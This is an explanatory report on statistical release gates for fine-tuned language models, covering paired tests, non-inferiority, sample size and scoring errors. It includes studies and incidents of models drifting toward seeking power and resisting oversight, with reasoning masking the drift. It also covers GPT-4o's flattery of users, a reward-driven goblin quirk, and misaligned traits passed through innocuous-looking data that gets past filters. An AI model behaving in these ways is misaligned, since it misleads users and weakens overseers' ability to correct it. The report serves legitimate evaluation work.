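A misalignment rate is hard to use in a gate without knowing how much it varies by chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, borrows a method from laboratory measurement. A disposition here is a stable tendency, such as accepting correction or turning down power the model doesn't need. The instrument measures three:

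- Self-interest, with 30 questions about whether the model would take more resources, access or influence than its task requires.
- Oversight, with 30 questions about whether the model accepts being stopped or modified.
- Harmful requests, with 35 requests that it ought to refuse.

Each of the first 60 questions comes in six wordings. A separate language model labels every reply as aligned or not, and the score is the change in the share of aligned replies.

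The null test checks that the measured difference is zero when nothing has changed. Every model answered every question twice, and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers. For self-interest, the difference averaged 0.6 points across 40 tests. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40, the number expected by chance.

The positive controls check that the test detects a known change. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. The comparison model trained on the same questions with only correct answers. Kaplan tested Qwen, which can reason before answering, with reasoning switched on and off. The table shows the change in aligned replies on self-interest, in points.

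| Share of harmful answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The Qwen model trained on 75% harmful answers looked the same as the one trained on correct advice when reasoning was on, but it gave far fewer aligned replies when reasoning was off. In a separate experiment with that model, a few sentences of reasoning hid most of the change. The drop in aligned replies was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of it.

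Only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, so the model did not appear to be hiding misaligned plans. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without it. A developer who tests with reasoning on and then switches it off to save money is releasing an untested configuration.

An overall score would not have shown the change even in the most harmful case. In a preliminary run with seven dispositions, self-interest fell by about 18 points, but the average fell by 2.6, which was within the noise. Kaplan then wrote new questions for the main experiments, because selecting the largest of several changes tends to overstate its size.

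Training on even the correct medical advice made the models refuse fewer harmful requests. Llama's refusal rate fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's fell by 31 with reasoning off. These comparisons were not planned in advance and used only 35 requests, but the results agree with the earlier studies of training on harmless data.

In the positive controls, the instrument detected the effects of deliberately harmful advice in two small models. These controls don't establish how well it would detect a subtler change from a company's ordinary data. With reasoning off, it could not reliably detect the effect of 25% harmful answers.

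### How far a wider suite can help

CapTrack uses about 19,300 test items, nearly seven times as many as the retailer's MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval tests combined, and some of its prompts run to more than 100,000 tokens. Thede and colleagues used about 47,000 GPU-hours for their main experiments, which included training and testing dozens of model versions. Testing one candidate would take far fewer GPU-hours, but the retailer would have to repeat the tests for every retrained candidate. A wider suite also produces more false alarms, since each extra test is another chance for a score to fall by luck.

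Many of the added tests need a language model as judge, and judges make mistakes. In CapTrack, judges score 14 of the 52 measures. When the researchers swapped judges, the measured changes typically varied by 1.1 points, which is small compared with a 16% loss but not with a 2% tolerance. Kaplan argues that a judge's errors cancel out because the same judge grades both models. That holds only if the errors stay the same, but fine-tuning often changes the style of the replies, which may change the errors. The judge in that study had trouble with replies based on a misunderstanding of the question. Excluding those replies removed three marginal findings but didn't change the main results.

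Test suites miss failures that nobody thought to test for. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on replies rewritten to sound kinder, with instructions to keep every fact unchanged. The models became less reliable and more likely to flatter users. Flattery also led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025. A furniture retailer could easily fine-tune a model for warmth, test only its accuracy about products, and miss these problems.

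Checking the training data can also miss problems. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any sequence with a sinister association, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, even though a person reading them would have found nothing objectionable.

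Measuring a model's internal activity might reveal a change that no test question covers, but it doesn't show whether the change is harmful. In Kaplan's study, fine-tuning Qwen on correct medical advice shifted its internal measure of power-seeking without making its replies less aligned. This shift was about twice as large as the further shift from harmful answers.

The retailer can get much of the benefit of a wider suite from a few hundred prompts based on its own work. The prompts should include requests in each language its customers use, conversations with several turns, questions with missing order numbers, harmful requests, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The retailer should run them with the reasoning settings it will use for customers. If it suspects that some of the 20,000 conversations contain bad advice, it can train a second model without those conversations and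 compare the two models.

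## How small a loss a benchmark comparison can detect

Each test in a gate has a limited number of questions, so a score can fall by a point or two by chance. The furniture retailer's candidate model got 70% of 1,000 MMLU questions right, down from 72% for the reference model. It missed 60 questions that the reference model got right and answered 40 correctly that the reference model missed. With a different 1,000 questions on the same subjects, the measured loss might have been zero or 4 points. The true loss is the one the retailer would measure with an unlimited supply of similar questions, and it may differ from 2 points.

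### Comparing the models question by question

The simplest method treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions. A score of a on n questions has a standard error of √(a(1−a)/n), which is roughly how much the score would vary from one sample of questions to another. The standard error is about 1.4 points for each of the retailer's models and 2.0 points for the difference between them. A 2-point loss is then one standard error, so two equally good models would show a loss at least that large 16% of the time.

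This method ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. Two unrelated models with these scores would disagree on about 412 of the 1,000 questions, while the retailer's models disagreed on 100. If a sample happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall, and most of that effect cancels out in the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends subtracting the two models' results on each question first and calculating the standard error from those differences. For questions with right or wrong answers, this gives

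$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{f-d^2}{n}}$$

where f is the flip rate and d the net change. With f = 0.10 and d = −0.02, the standard error is 1.0 point, half the earlier figure.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use an exact test that applies the same idea. The 660 questions that both models got right and the 240 that both got wrong can't show which model is better, so the test leaves them out. If the models are equally accurate, each of the 100 flips is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the chance of at least 60 heads in 100 tosses:

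$$p = \sum_{k=60}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\,\frac{1}{2^{100}} \approx 0.028$$

This is a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947, made one-sided because a gate checks only for losses. It uses the raw counts, without Harmon and colleagues' correction for lucky guesses, because guesses that change at random are part of the noise.

The retailer's loss is significant at the usual 5% level in the question-by-question test but not in the simpler one. The table compares the retailer's candidate with two others whose accuracy also falls from 72% to 70%.

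| Lost | Gained | Flip rate | p, question by question | p, as separate samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2% | 0.000001 | 0.16 |
| 60 | 40 | 10% | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 180 | 38% | 0.16 | 0.16 |

More flips add noise, which makes a loss of a given size harder to detect. The same 2-point loss is almost certainly real in the first row but could easily be due to chance in the last.

A high flip rate alone is not evidence of harm. Kübler and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with several versions that used lower-precision numbers, on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. In one version, 8.7% of the questions flipped and accuracy did not fall, while in another, 9.0% flipped and accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points (p = 0.00002).

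Some questions flip even when the weights stay the same. When Kübler and colleagues reran the original model with different software or hardware, or simply a second time, between 1.3% and 2.8% of the questions flipped. The model always chose its most probable token, so in theory its answers should have stayed the same. But computers round at every step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one the model chooses, which can change the rest of the answer too.

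### Losses that go unnoticed

The standard error also gives an upper limit on the retailer's loss. At a one-sided confidence level of 95%, the limit is the measured loss plus 1.645 standard errors, or 2.0 + 1.6 = 3.6 points. A gate with a tolerance of 2 points would have passed this MMLU result, since the measured loss was exactly 2 points, yet the data are compatible with a true loss of 3 points or more.

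A test's power is the chance that it detects a loss of a given size. For a true loss of δ, Kübler and colleagues give it as approximately

$$1-\Phi\left(1.645-\delta\sqrt{n/f}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. At the retailer's flip rate of 10%, the formula gives these figures:

| True loss | Chance of detection, 1,000 questions | Chance of detection, all 14,042 MMLU questions |
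|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 13% | 59% |
| 1 point | 26% | 98% |
| 2 points | 64% | over 99% |
| 3 points | 91% | over 99% |

With 1,000 questions, the retailer would miss a true loss of 1 point about three times in four, but it would nearly always detect the loss with all of MMLU.

Larger tests can detect even smaller losses. Kübler and colleagues used 20,282 questions and found a loss of 0.3 points in a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B, but the evidence was modest. They calculated three p-values for each model, each combining the benchmarks in a different way, and the values for this model were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076.

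Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions that never flip, because they use compute without helping the test. They ran the original Llama 3.1 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness in its answers, and found that 5,604 of the 12,032 questions gave the same result every time. The remaining questions accounted for 86% to 89% of the flips in two compressed models. Removing questions this way is riskier for a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can change answers the original model always got right, and those may be the losses that matter most.

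### Finding no loss and showing that the loss is small

If the retailer had used only 100 MMLU questions and found 6 lost and 4 gained, the measured loss would still be 2 points, but the p-value would be 0.38. If its rule were to release any candidate without a significant loss, the candidate that failed the larger test would have passed this one, so a developer could make release more likely by using fewer questions.

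A non-inferiority test avoids this by reversing the burden of proof. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, set it out as a choice between two hypotheses:

$$H_0: d \le -\Delta \qquad\text{versus}\qquad H_1: d > -\Delta$$

Here d is the candidate's true accuracy minus the reference model's, and Δ is the tolerance. The developer assumes that the candidate is worse by at least Δ and releases it only if the results reject that assumption. This means the upper limit on the loss has to be below Δ. Hong and colleagues say the tolerance should be based on knowledge of the application, so that any smaller loss would be unimportant in practice.

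The next table shows how often a candidate would pass under each of three rules if the flip rate is 10%. It uses the retailer's tolerance of 3 points and a 5% significance level.

| Rule for release | No true loss, 1,000 questions | True loss of 4 points, 1,000 questions | No true loss, 100 questions | True loss of 4 points, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed fall of at most 3 points | over 99% | 16% | 83% | 38% |
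| No significant loss | 95% | 1% | 95% | 65% |
| Loss shown to be below 3 points | 91% | under 1% | 24% | 2% |

Only the last rule protects users when the test is small, but with 100 questions it also blocks three-quarters of the candidates that have lost nothing. The first rule has about an even chance of blocking a candidate whose true loss equals the tolerance.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a more lenient version of the second rule, one that blocks a candidate only if its loss is significantly greater than the tolerance. The simulation used 512 test examples, a tolerance of 2 points, and a candidate with a true loss of 2.2 points. The lenient rule released this candidate in 93% of trials, compared with 41% for a rule based only on the observed loss and 3% for a non-inferiority test.

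Many real comparisons can't establish whether there was a loss. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals, each on one test. Of the 309 comparisons of newer compressed models, 17% showed that the two models differed by less than 2 points in either direction, and 6% showed a significant difference. In 78%, the test was too small to show either.

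The retailer's candidate passed its original gate on all three benchmarks. The results look different under a non-inferiority test, if the flip rate was 10% on each:

| Benchmark | Questions | Observed change in points | Upper limit on the loss | Shown to be below 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1,000 | −2.0 | 3.6 | No |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | +0.5 | 0.9 | Yes |
| IFEval | 541 | −2.5 | 4.7 | No |

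The retailer would keep its old model at least until it had run more MMLU questions, which might take a long time. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on real models that recognise handwritten digits, the old model stayed in place in every run because the tests had too little power, even after further training raised average accuracy.

### How many questions a gate needs

A developer can work out the number of questions before testing. Singh gives the formula

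$$n = \left(\frac{(1.6449+0.8416)\sqrt{f}}{m}\right)^2$$

where m is the tolerance. The first constant sets the chance of wrongly passing a candidate whose loss equals the tolerance at 5%. The second gives a candidate with no true loss an 80% chance of passing. For MMLU, with a typical flip rate of 14% and a tolerance of 2 points, n is 2,164.

The next table shows what a tolerance of 2 points requires on four benchmarks. The typical flip rate is the median in Singh's comparisons, and the high rate is the upper quartile.

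| Benchmark | Questions it contains | Typical flip rate | Questions needed | Questions needed at a high flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 14.0% | 2,164 | 4,005 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 5.3% | 827 | 913 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 7.7% | 1,184 | 3,068 |
| IFEval | 541 | 5.2% | 800 | 1,108 |

IFEval is too small for a tolerance of 2 points, even at the typical rate. The figures for IFEval and MMLU-Pro are less certain than the others because they come from only eight and five comparisons, respectively. A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily need more questions. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, needs only 749 because compressed models flipped fewer of its answers.

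Singh presents the formula as the requirement for an equivalence test, which has to rule out both a loss and a gain larger than the tolerance. The second constant, 0.8416, is too small for that. A model with no true change would have a 20% chance of failing on each side, so it would pass only 60% of the time. To pass 80% of the time, it can have only a 10% chance of failing on each side, which raises the constant to 1.2816 and the MMLU requirement to 2,998 questions. A regression gate doesn't need to rule out gains, so 0.8416 is correct for the retailer.

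The flip rates are a more serious limitation because they were measured on compressed models, and fine-tuning can change a model more than compression does. In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), fine-tuning lowered Qwen-2-7B's accuracy on MATH, a competition mathematics test, from 46.2% to 39.7%. The model went from right to wrong on 9.1% of the questions, so it must have gone from wrong to right on 2.6%, for a flip rate of about 12%. Cacioli's comparisons of model versions found reliable changes on 21% and 28% of questions.

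In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found across more than 100,000 pairs of models that the standard error of the difference between two models is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. For a model with 72% accuracy, that corresponds to a flip rate of about 20%. This is a cautious figure for planning because a model and its fine-tuned copy will often be more alike than two models from different developers.

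| Flip rate | Tolerance of 1 point | Tolerance of 2 points | Tolerance of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,183 | 1,546 | 687 |
| 20% | 12,366 | 3,092 | 1,374 |
| 30% | 18,548 | 4,637 | 2,061 |

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of questions needed. The retailer can estimate its own flip rate by running both models on a few hundred questions that it won't use in the release test.

These numbers also assume that the candidate has lost nothing, which is optimistic after fine-tuning. If it has a true loss, m in the formula is replaced by the tolerance minus that loss. For a true loss of 2 points, a tolerance of 3 and a flip rate of 10%, the difference is 1 point and the retailer needs 6,183 questions. MMLU has 14,042. If the retailer ran them all and again found a 2-point loss with 10% of the answers flipped, the upper limit would be 2.4 points and the candidate would pass on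 MMLU.

Published claims rarely give readers what they need for such a calculation. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, taken from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation. None stated a tolerance in advance, and none came with question-by-question results for the tests it relied on. Five gave too little information to assess. Of the other 11, only one used too few questions for a tolerance of 2 points, and it fell just short. At that fairly generous tolerance, missing information was a bigger problem than sample size.

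A matching score is weak evidence that two models behave alike. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test with 198 geography questions, the compressed model missed 34 questions that the original got right and correctly answered 34 that the original missed.

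### Repeated answers and related questions

Part of the noise comes from the choice of questions, and part from the model, which may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Wang calls these data noise and prediction noise. Only prediction noise shrinks when each model answers every question several times. With K answers per question, the standard error becomes

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{data}} + V_{\text{prediction}}/K}{n}}$$

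where the two variances describe the difference between the models. Suppose that 0.03 of the retailer's total variance of 0.10 is data noise and 0.07 is prediction noise. Four answers per question would lower the standard error from 1.0 point to 0.69. However many more it collected, the standard error would stay above 0.55.

Averaging often helps a great deal because prediction noise was usually the larger part in Wang's measurements. HumanEval, with only 164 programming problems, shows the difference. For two models that each solve about half of them, Wang gives these approximate thresholds for significance in a two-sided test:

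| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Separate samples, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Separate samples, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Problem by problem, one answer each | 8 points |
| Problem by problem, averaged answers | 2 to 4 points |

When a model answers each question several times, its score on a question can be a fraction, such as three out of four, so the coin-toss test no longer fits. Miller's method of subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question still works. But treating four answers to each of 1,000 questions as 4,000 separate questions will make the result look more certain than it is.

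Miller advises against having the model always choose its most probable token, which developers sometimes do to try to remove the noise. This setting may turn a 60% chance of answering a question correctly into certain success, and a 40% chance into certain failure. The answers then stop varying between attempts, but the results vary more between questions. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found about the same total noise with low and high randomness. A retailer whose model answers customers with some randomness would also be testing a setting it doesn't use.

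Treating related questions as independent can also make a benchmark result look more certain than it is. Reading tests often have many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error of a model's score three times as large. On a mathematics test with the same 250 problems in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. The standard error of the difference between two models may change by a different amount, but a developer can calculate it by treating all questions about the same passage or problem as a group. The retailer should do this if it takes several test prompts from the same customer conversation.

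### Several benchmarks and several candidates

If a gate runs ten independent tests at the 5% level and blocks a release if any loss is significant, a candidate model that has lost nothing has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of being blocked.

Holm's correction reduces the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The developer sorts the ten p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) applied the correction to the published MMLU scores of nine models, which allow 36 pairwise comparisons. Even with 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after the correction. Those three gaps were 0.8 to 1.3 points. Chandrahas had only the total scores and so treated them as separate samples. Question-by-question results might have separated some of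 these models.

This correction reduces a gate's false alarms by making it less able to detect real losses. If the retailer used ten benchmarks, its MMLU result would need a p-value below 0.005 to count as a loss on its own, so 0.028 would no longer block the release. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the lenient rule released a harmful candidate 93% of the time with one group of questions. It did so 99.7% of the time with 32 groups, when only one group had an excessive loss and the test was corrected for the number of groups.

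Kübler and colleagues instead combine the benchmarks into a single result, in three ways:

- The pooled test adds up all the lost and gained questions and treats them as one large benchmark. It works best when the model has become slightly worse at everything.
- The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss and simulates how strong the largest such result would be by chance. It suits a loss confined to one ability.
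- Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the separate p-values and is a compromise between the other two.

The three tests can disagree. One compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.1 points overall, and its pooled p-value was 0.21. The max-drop test gave a p-value of 0.014 and Fisher's method gave 0.013, which suggests that the damage was concentrated in part of the suite. Narrow fine-tuning can also damage one ability and spare the rest, so a pooled test alone would be a poor choice for the retailer. Kübler and colleagues raise an alarm if any of the three p-values is below 5%. This rule guarantees only that the false alarm rate stays below 15%, although the rate was usually lower in their simulations.

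Non-inferiority tests need no such correction if the candidate has to pass on every benchmark. A harmful candidate has an excessive loss on at least one benchmark, and its chance of passing that one, and therefore of passing them all, is at most 5%. But good candidates fail more often as benchmarks are added. If a good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it has a 51% chance of passing three and an 11% chance of passing ten. A developer who adds benchmarks therefore needs more questions on each one to keep the same chance of passing a good candidate.

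Testing many candidates requires a correction. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. When they tested each at the 5% level and released any that passed, at least one was released in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. A retailer that trains 20 versions with different learning rates could instead use one set of questions to choose the best version and a fresh set to test only that one. It could also fix an order in advance, test the versions one by one, and stop at the first failure.

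Whichever method the retailer uses, the result applies only to the model it tested. Singh compared two compression methods on eight combinations of model and benchmark, repeating each comparison with five random samples of calibration data. In five of the eight, the choice of sample changed which method performed better. Fine-tuning also involves chance, so the same training recipe could pass the gate this quarter and fail it next quarter.

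### When the scoring program changes the result

All these calculations assume that each answer was marked correctly. Singh shows how much a score can depend on the program that does the marking. Widely used testing software includes two filters for extracting the final number from a GSM8K answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 23.2% with the strict filter and 56.6% with the flexible one on the same answers. The strict filter had rejected 617 of 1,000 answers, many because the model wrote "$18" where the filter required "18".

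Singh then changed one test setting at a time on the uncompressed model, using 400 MMLU questions and 200 GSM8K questions. Each change flipped between 0.8 and 1.6 times as many answers as compression did. Singh tested only one small model, but the effect is large enough to hide any loss discussed here or be mistaken for one.

Using the same filter for both models doesn't fully solve the problem. The retailer's 20,000 conversations are full of prices, so fine-tuning could easily teach its model to put a dollar sign before numbers. The strict filter would then mark many correct GSM8K answers wrong for the candidate but not for the reference model. A McNemar test would give an extremely small p-value, and adding questions would make it smaller. The loss would be real if the retailer's software also rejected dollar signs, and otherwise it would be a scoring error. The quickest check before deciding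 is to read 20 or 30 of the answers marked wrong only for the candidate.

### Losses that matter to users

Miller's formulas treat the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of similar questions. For MMLU, that larger set is something like all exam questions in 57 subjects. The retailer can't use a tight limit on the loss across those questions to work out how much worse the candidate has become at explaining a warranty.

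With enough questions, even a trivial loss becomes statistically significant. At a flip rate of 4%, a test with 25,000 questions would detect a loss of 0.3 points about three times in four, though few customers would notice it. A serious problem can also be too rare for the test to detect. If the candidate gave dangerous advice about bleach in 2 of 1,000 answers and the reference model never did, the p-value would be 0.25, but those two answers would be reason enough for a retailer not to release the candidate.

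The most relevant test is usually the smallest. Suppose the retailer writes 300 prompts from its own work and 10% of the results flip, half from pass to fail and half from fail to pass. The observed loss is zero, but its upper limit is just over 3 points, so the candidate would narrowly fail a non-inferiority test at the original tolerance. If a failure that should never happen doesn't occur in any of the 300 prompts, its true rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to 100 affected customers in a month with 10,000 conversations.

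## Release gates in use, and how they fail as decision rules

Even a developer who measures a loss precisely must decide how much loss is acceptable, which earlier model to compare with, and what to do when the evidence conflicts. Three published gates reflect different choices.

### A gate based on overlapping intervals

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues had AI agents invent fine-tuning methods to make small models safer, and used a gate to reject methods that damaged general ability. Each candidate answers 300 MMLU questions, 200 GSM8K problems and 200 IFEval prompts. The gate calculates a 95% confidence interval around each score and passes the candidate if, on every benchmark, the top of its interval is at least as high as the bottom of the reference model's.

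The rule has no stated tolerance, but the sample sizes imply one. Suppose the reference model has the furniture retailer's scores. With 300 questions, the interval around its MMLU score of 72% extends down 5.1 points, to 66.9%. The interval around a candidate's score of 61.4% extends up 5.5 points, also to 66.9%, so a candidate can score 10.6 points below the reference model and still just pass.

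| Benchmark | Questions | Reference model | Lowest passing score | Largest fall that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 300 | 72.0% | 61.4% | 10.6 points |
| GSM8K | 200 | 84.0% | 72.7% | 11.3 points |
| IFEval | 200 | 78.0% | 65.7% | 12.3 points |

Chen and colleagues give a similar limit, roughly 11 to 13 points, and write that the gate "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". In all ten of their main experiments, the chosen candidate passed the gate even though its IFEval score fell, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Such a consistent decline is hard to attribute to chance, but the gate is applied to each candidate separately.

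The rule is so lenient partly because it treats the two scores as unrelated, although both models answered the same questions. If 10% of the answers flipped between right and wrong, a question-by-question test on the same 300 MMLU questions would flag a loss of about 3 points without any further evaluation.

### A gate with four checks

The gate in *The Frontier Must Grow* belongs to a system that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on problems the model has set itself. A candidate has to pass four checks:

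- **Improvement:** it beats the current release in a question-by-question test at the 5% level, with each group of related questions counting once.
- **Retention:** its accuracy falls by no more than 5 points on the test belonging to any earlier release.
- **General ability:** its accuracy falls by no more than 2 points on a fixed set of general questions.
- **Serving:** the software that will answer users loads the right model and gives the same answer as the training software on at least 75% of up to eight questions.

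If nobody has run a check, the candidate fails it. This prevents a missing result from counting as a good one.

The general check originally had only 40 questions. One net lost answer is 2.5 points, as the paper notes, so a limit of 2 points allowed no net loss. If 4 of the 40 answers flip at random, a candidate that is no worse will fail 31% of the time. A later version has 200 questions. If 20 of those answers flip at random, such a candidate will fail 13% of the time.

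The retention check can miss forgotten facts because it uses questions that the developer kept out of each earlier release's training data. When a release taught the model facts, those questions cover facts the model was never taught, so a candidate could forget everything the earlier release learned and still pass.

The paper gives no error rates for the four checks together. Its main experiments used a simpler gate, which accepted any candidate with a net gain on a set of development questions. All twelve candidates passed, although three of the gains were not statistically significant at the system's set level.

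### A gate that estimates the risk of a loss

In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) at the Italian firm Protom Group describe their own product, a release gate for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. The gate uses the pass rates of the candidate and the version it is compared with to estimate the probability that the candidate is worse by more than 3 points. It blocks the release if that probability is at least 80%. Under its strict setting, it sends the case to a person if the probability is between 40% and 80%.

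They compared this with a plain rule that releases a candidate if its observed pass rate is at most 3 points below the reference version's. In each simulation, the candidate's true pass rate was 5 points below the reference version's, equal to it, or 5 points above it. The table shows the percentage of candidates released.

| Test cases | 5 points worse: plain rule | 5 points worse: AGO | No change: plain rule | No change: AGO | 5 points better: plain rule | 5 points better: AGO |
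|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8 | 33.0 | 59.7 | 51.4 | 76.7 | 71.5 |
| 100 | 38.4 | 29.9 | 76.6 | 70.0 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 22.2 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 |

AGO released fewer harmful candidates at every test size but also held back more harmless ones. Under its default setting, which calls for human review only at 50% or above, it released 29.8% to 43.9% of the harmful candidates, sometimes at least as many as the plain rule did.

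A stricter plain rule would do about as well as AGO. By a normal approximation, a tolerance of 2 points with 200 test cases would release roughly a fifth of the harmful candidates and almost three-quarters of the unchanged ones. AGO's more distinctive feature is the option of human review, to which it sent 41.6% of the harmful candidates with 200 cases. The simulation doesn't include the reviewers, so it can't show how many of those they would have stopped.

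### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

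Before the release, the offline test results, including those for behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet no test in its release process measured it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

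OpenAI then chose the favourable numbers over the testers' doubts and released the update because of the positive user trial. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the testers. The user trials were also not independent evidence, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings as a training reward, and such ratings are among the measures it uses to judge trials. A model trained to earn approval can do well on that measure without being more useful.

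It is harder to say how much the testers' doubts should have counted, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If most new models seem slightly off to at least one tester, a rule that blocks a release over any such doubt would block most releases. A more workable rule would require the developer to investigate the doubt before release, for instance by writing a few dozen prompts in which a user proposes a bad idea and comparing the old and new models' replies.

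OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even without precise measurements. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before general release. The sycophancy tests address the known failure, but allowing qualitative evidence to block a release is a broader change because it could also apply to a problem nobody has built a test for yet.

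### Later faults in training and serving

A model's answers can also get worse without retraining. Between August and early September 2025, users complained about the quality of Claude's answers, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributed the decline to three infrastructure bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some replies, and made the system choose poorer replies too often.

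Complaints about Claude Code, a programming tool, led to another investigation in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identified three causes, none of them in the model's training:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on 10 April.
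- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short, which made the code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic ran a broader set of tests only after the complaints, and one of them showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic has since promised to run broad tests on every change to the tool's instructions and to have its staff use the public version more.

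Training did cause a stranger fault in OpenAI's models, which increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors from GPT-5.1 onwards. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), it had trained the model to adopt an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward for this tended to favour replies that mentioned such creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of goblins. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion whether or not the model was given the personality's instructions. The developers then reused some of the model's replies as training examples, which reinforced the behaviour.

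| Case | Source of the fault | Could a comparison of old and new weights reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Training | Yes, with a test of sycophancy |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Servers and software | No |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Default setting, caching bug and instructions | No |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | Training | Yes, with a count of unusual words |

To detect serving faults, a developer has to test the complete system that users will reach. The serving check in *The Frontier Must Grow* is a start, but its eight questions can reliably catch only gross errors, such as loading the wrong model. If a bug changed one answer in ten, the system would still pass about 96% of the time.

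### Averages and separate limits

A good average can hide a serious loss in one ability, and adding more benchmarks makes this worse. With ten benchmarks, a 15-point drop on one lowers the average by only 1.5 points.

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which a developer divides the test into slices of related cases, and the new version fails if any slice scores below its threshold. The method depends on choosing good slices. If the retailer puts its French questions in the same slice as a much larger number of English ones, the slice's average score can still hide a drop on the French questions.

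Weighting losses by the number of customers affected doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the retailer handles 10,000 conversations a month, 3% of them in French, and the new model fails in an additional 20% of the French ones, or 60 more a month. The rise in accepted replies from 61% to 83% improves about 2,200 conversations. The total strongly favours release, although French-speaking customers get a much worse service. A separate limit for French ensures that somebody at the retailer decides whether that is acceptable.

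AGO also blocks a release over a single critical failure, such as a leak of personal data or use of a forbidden phrase, whatever the other scores. This rule needs a very accurate detector. If a language-model judge wrongly reports a critical failure in 1% of harmless replies, a test with 300 prompts has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. Ordinary software can check for most of the faults on AGO's critical list, such as a missing source document.

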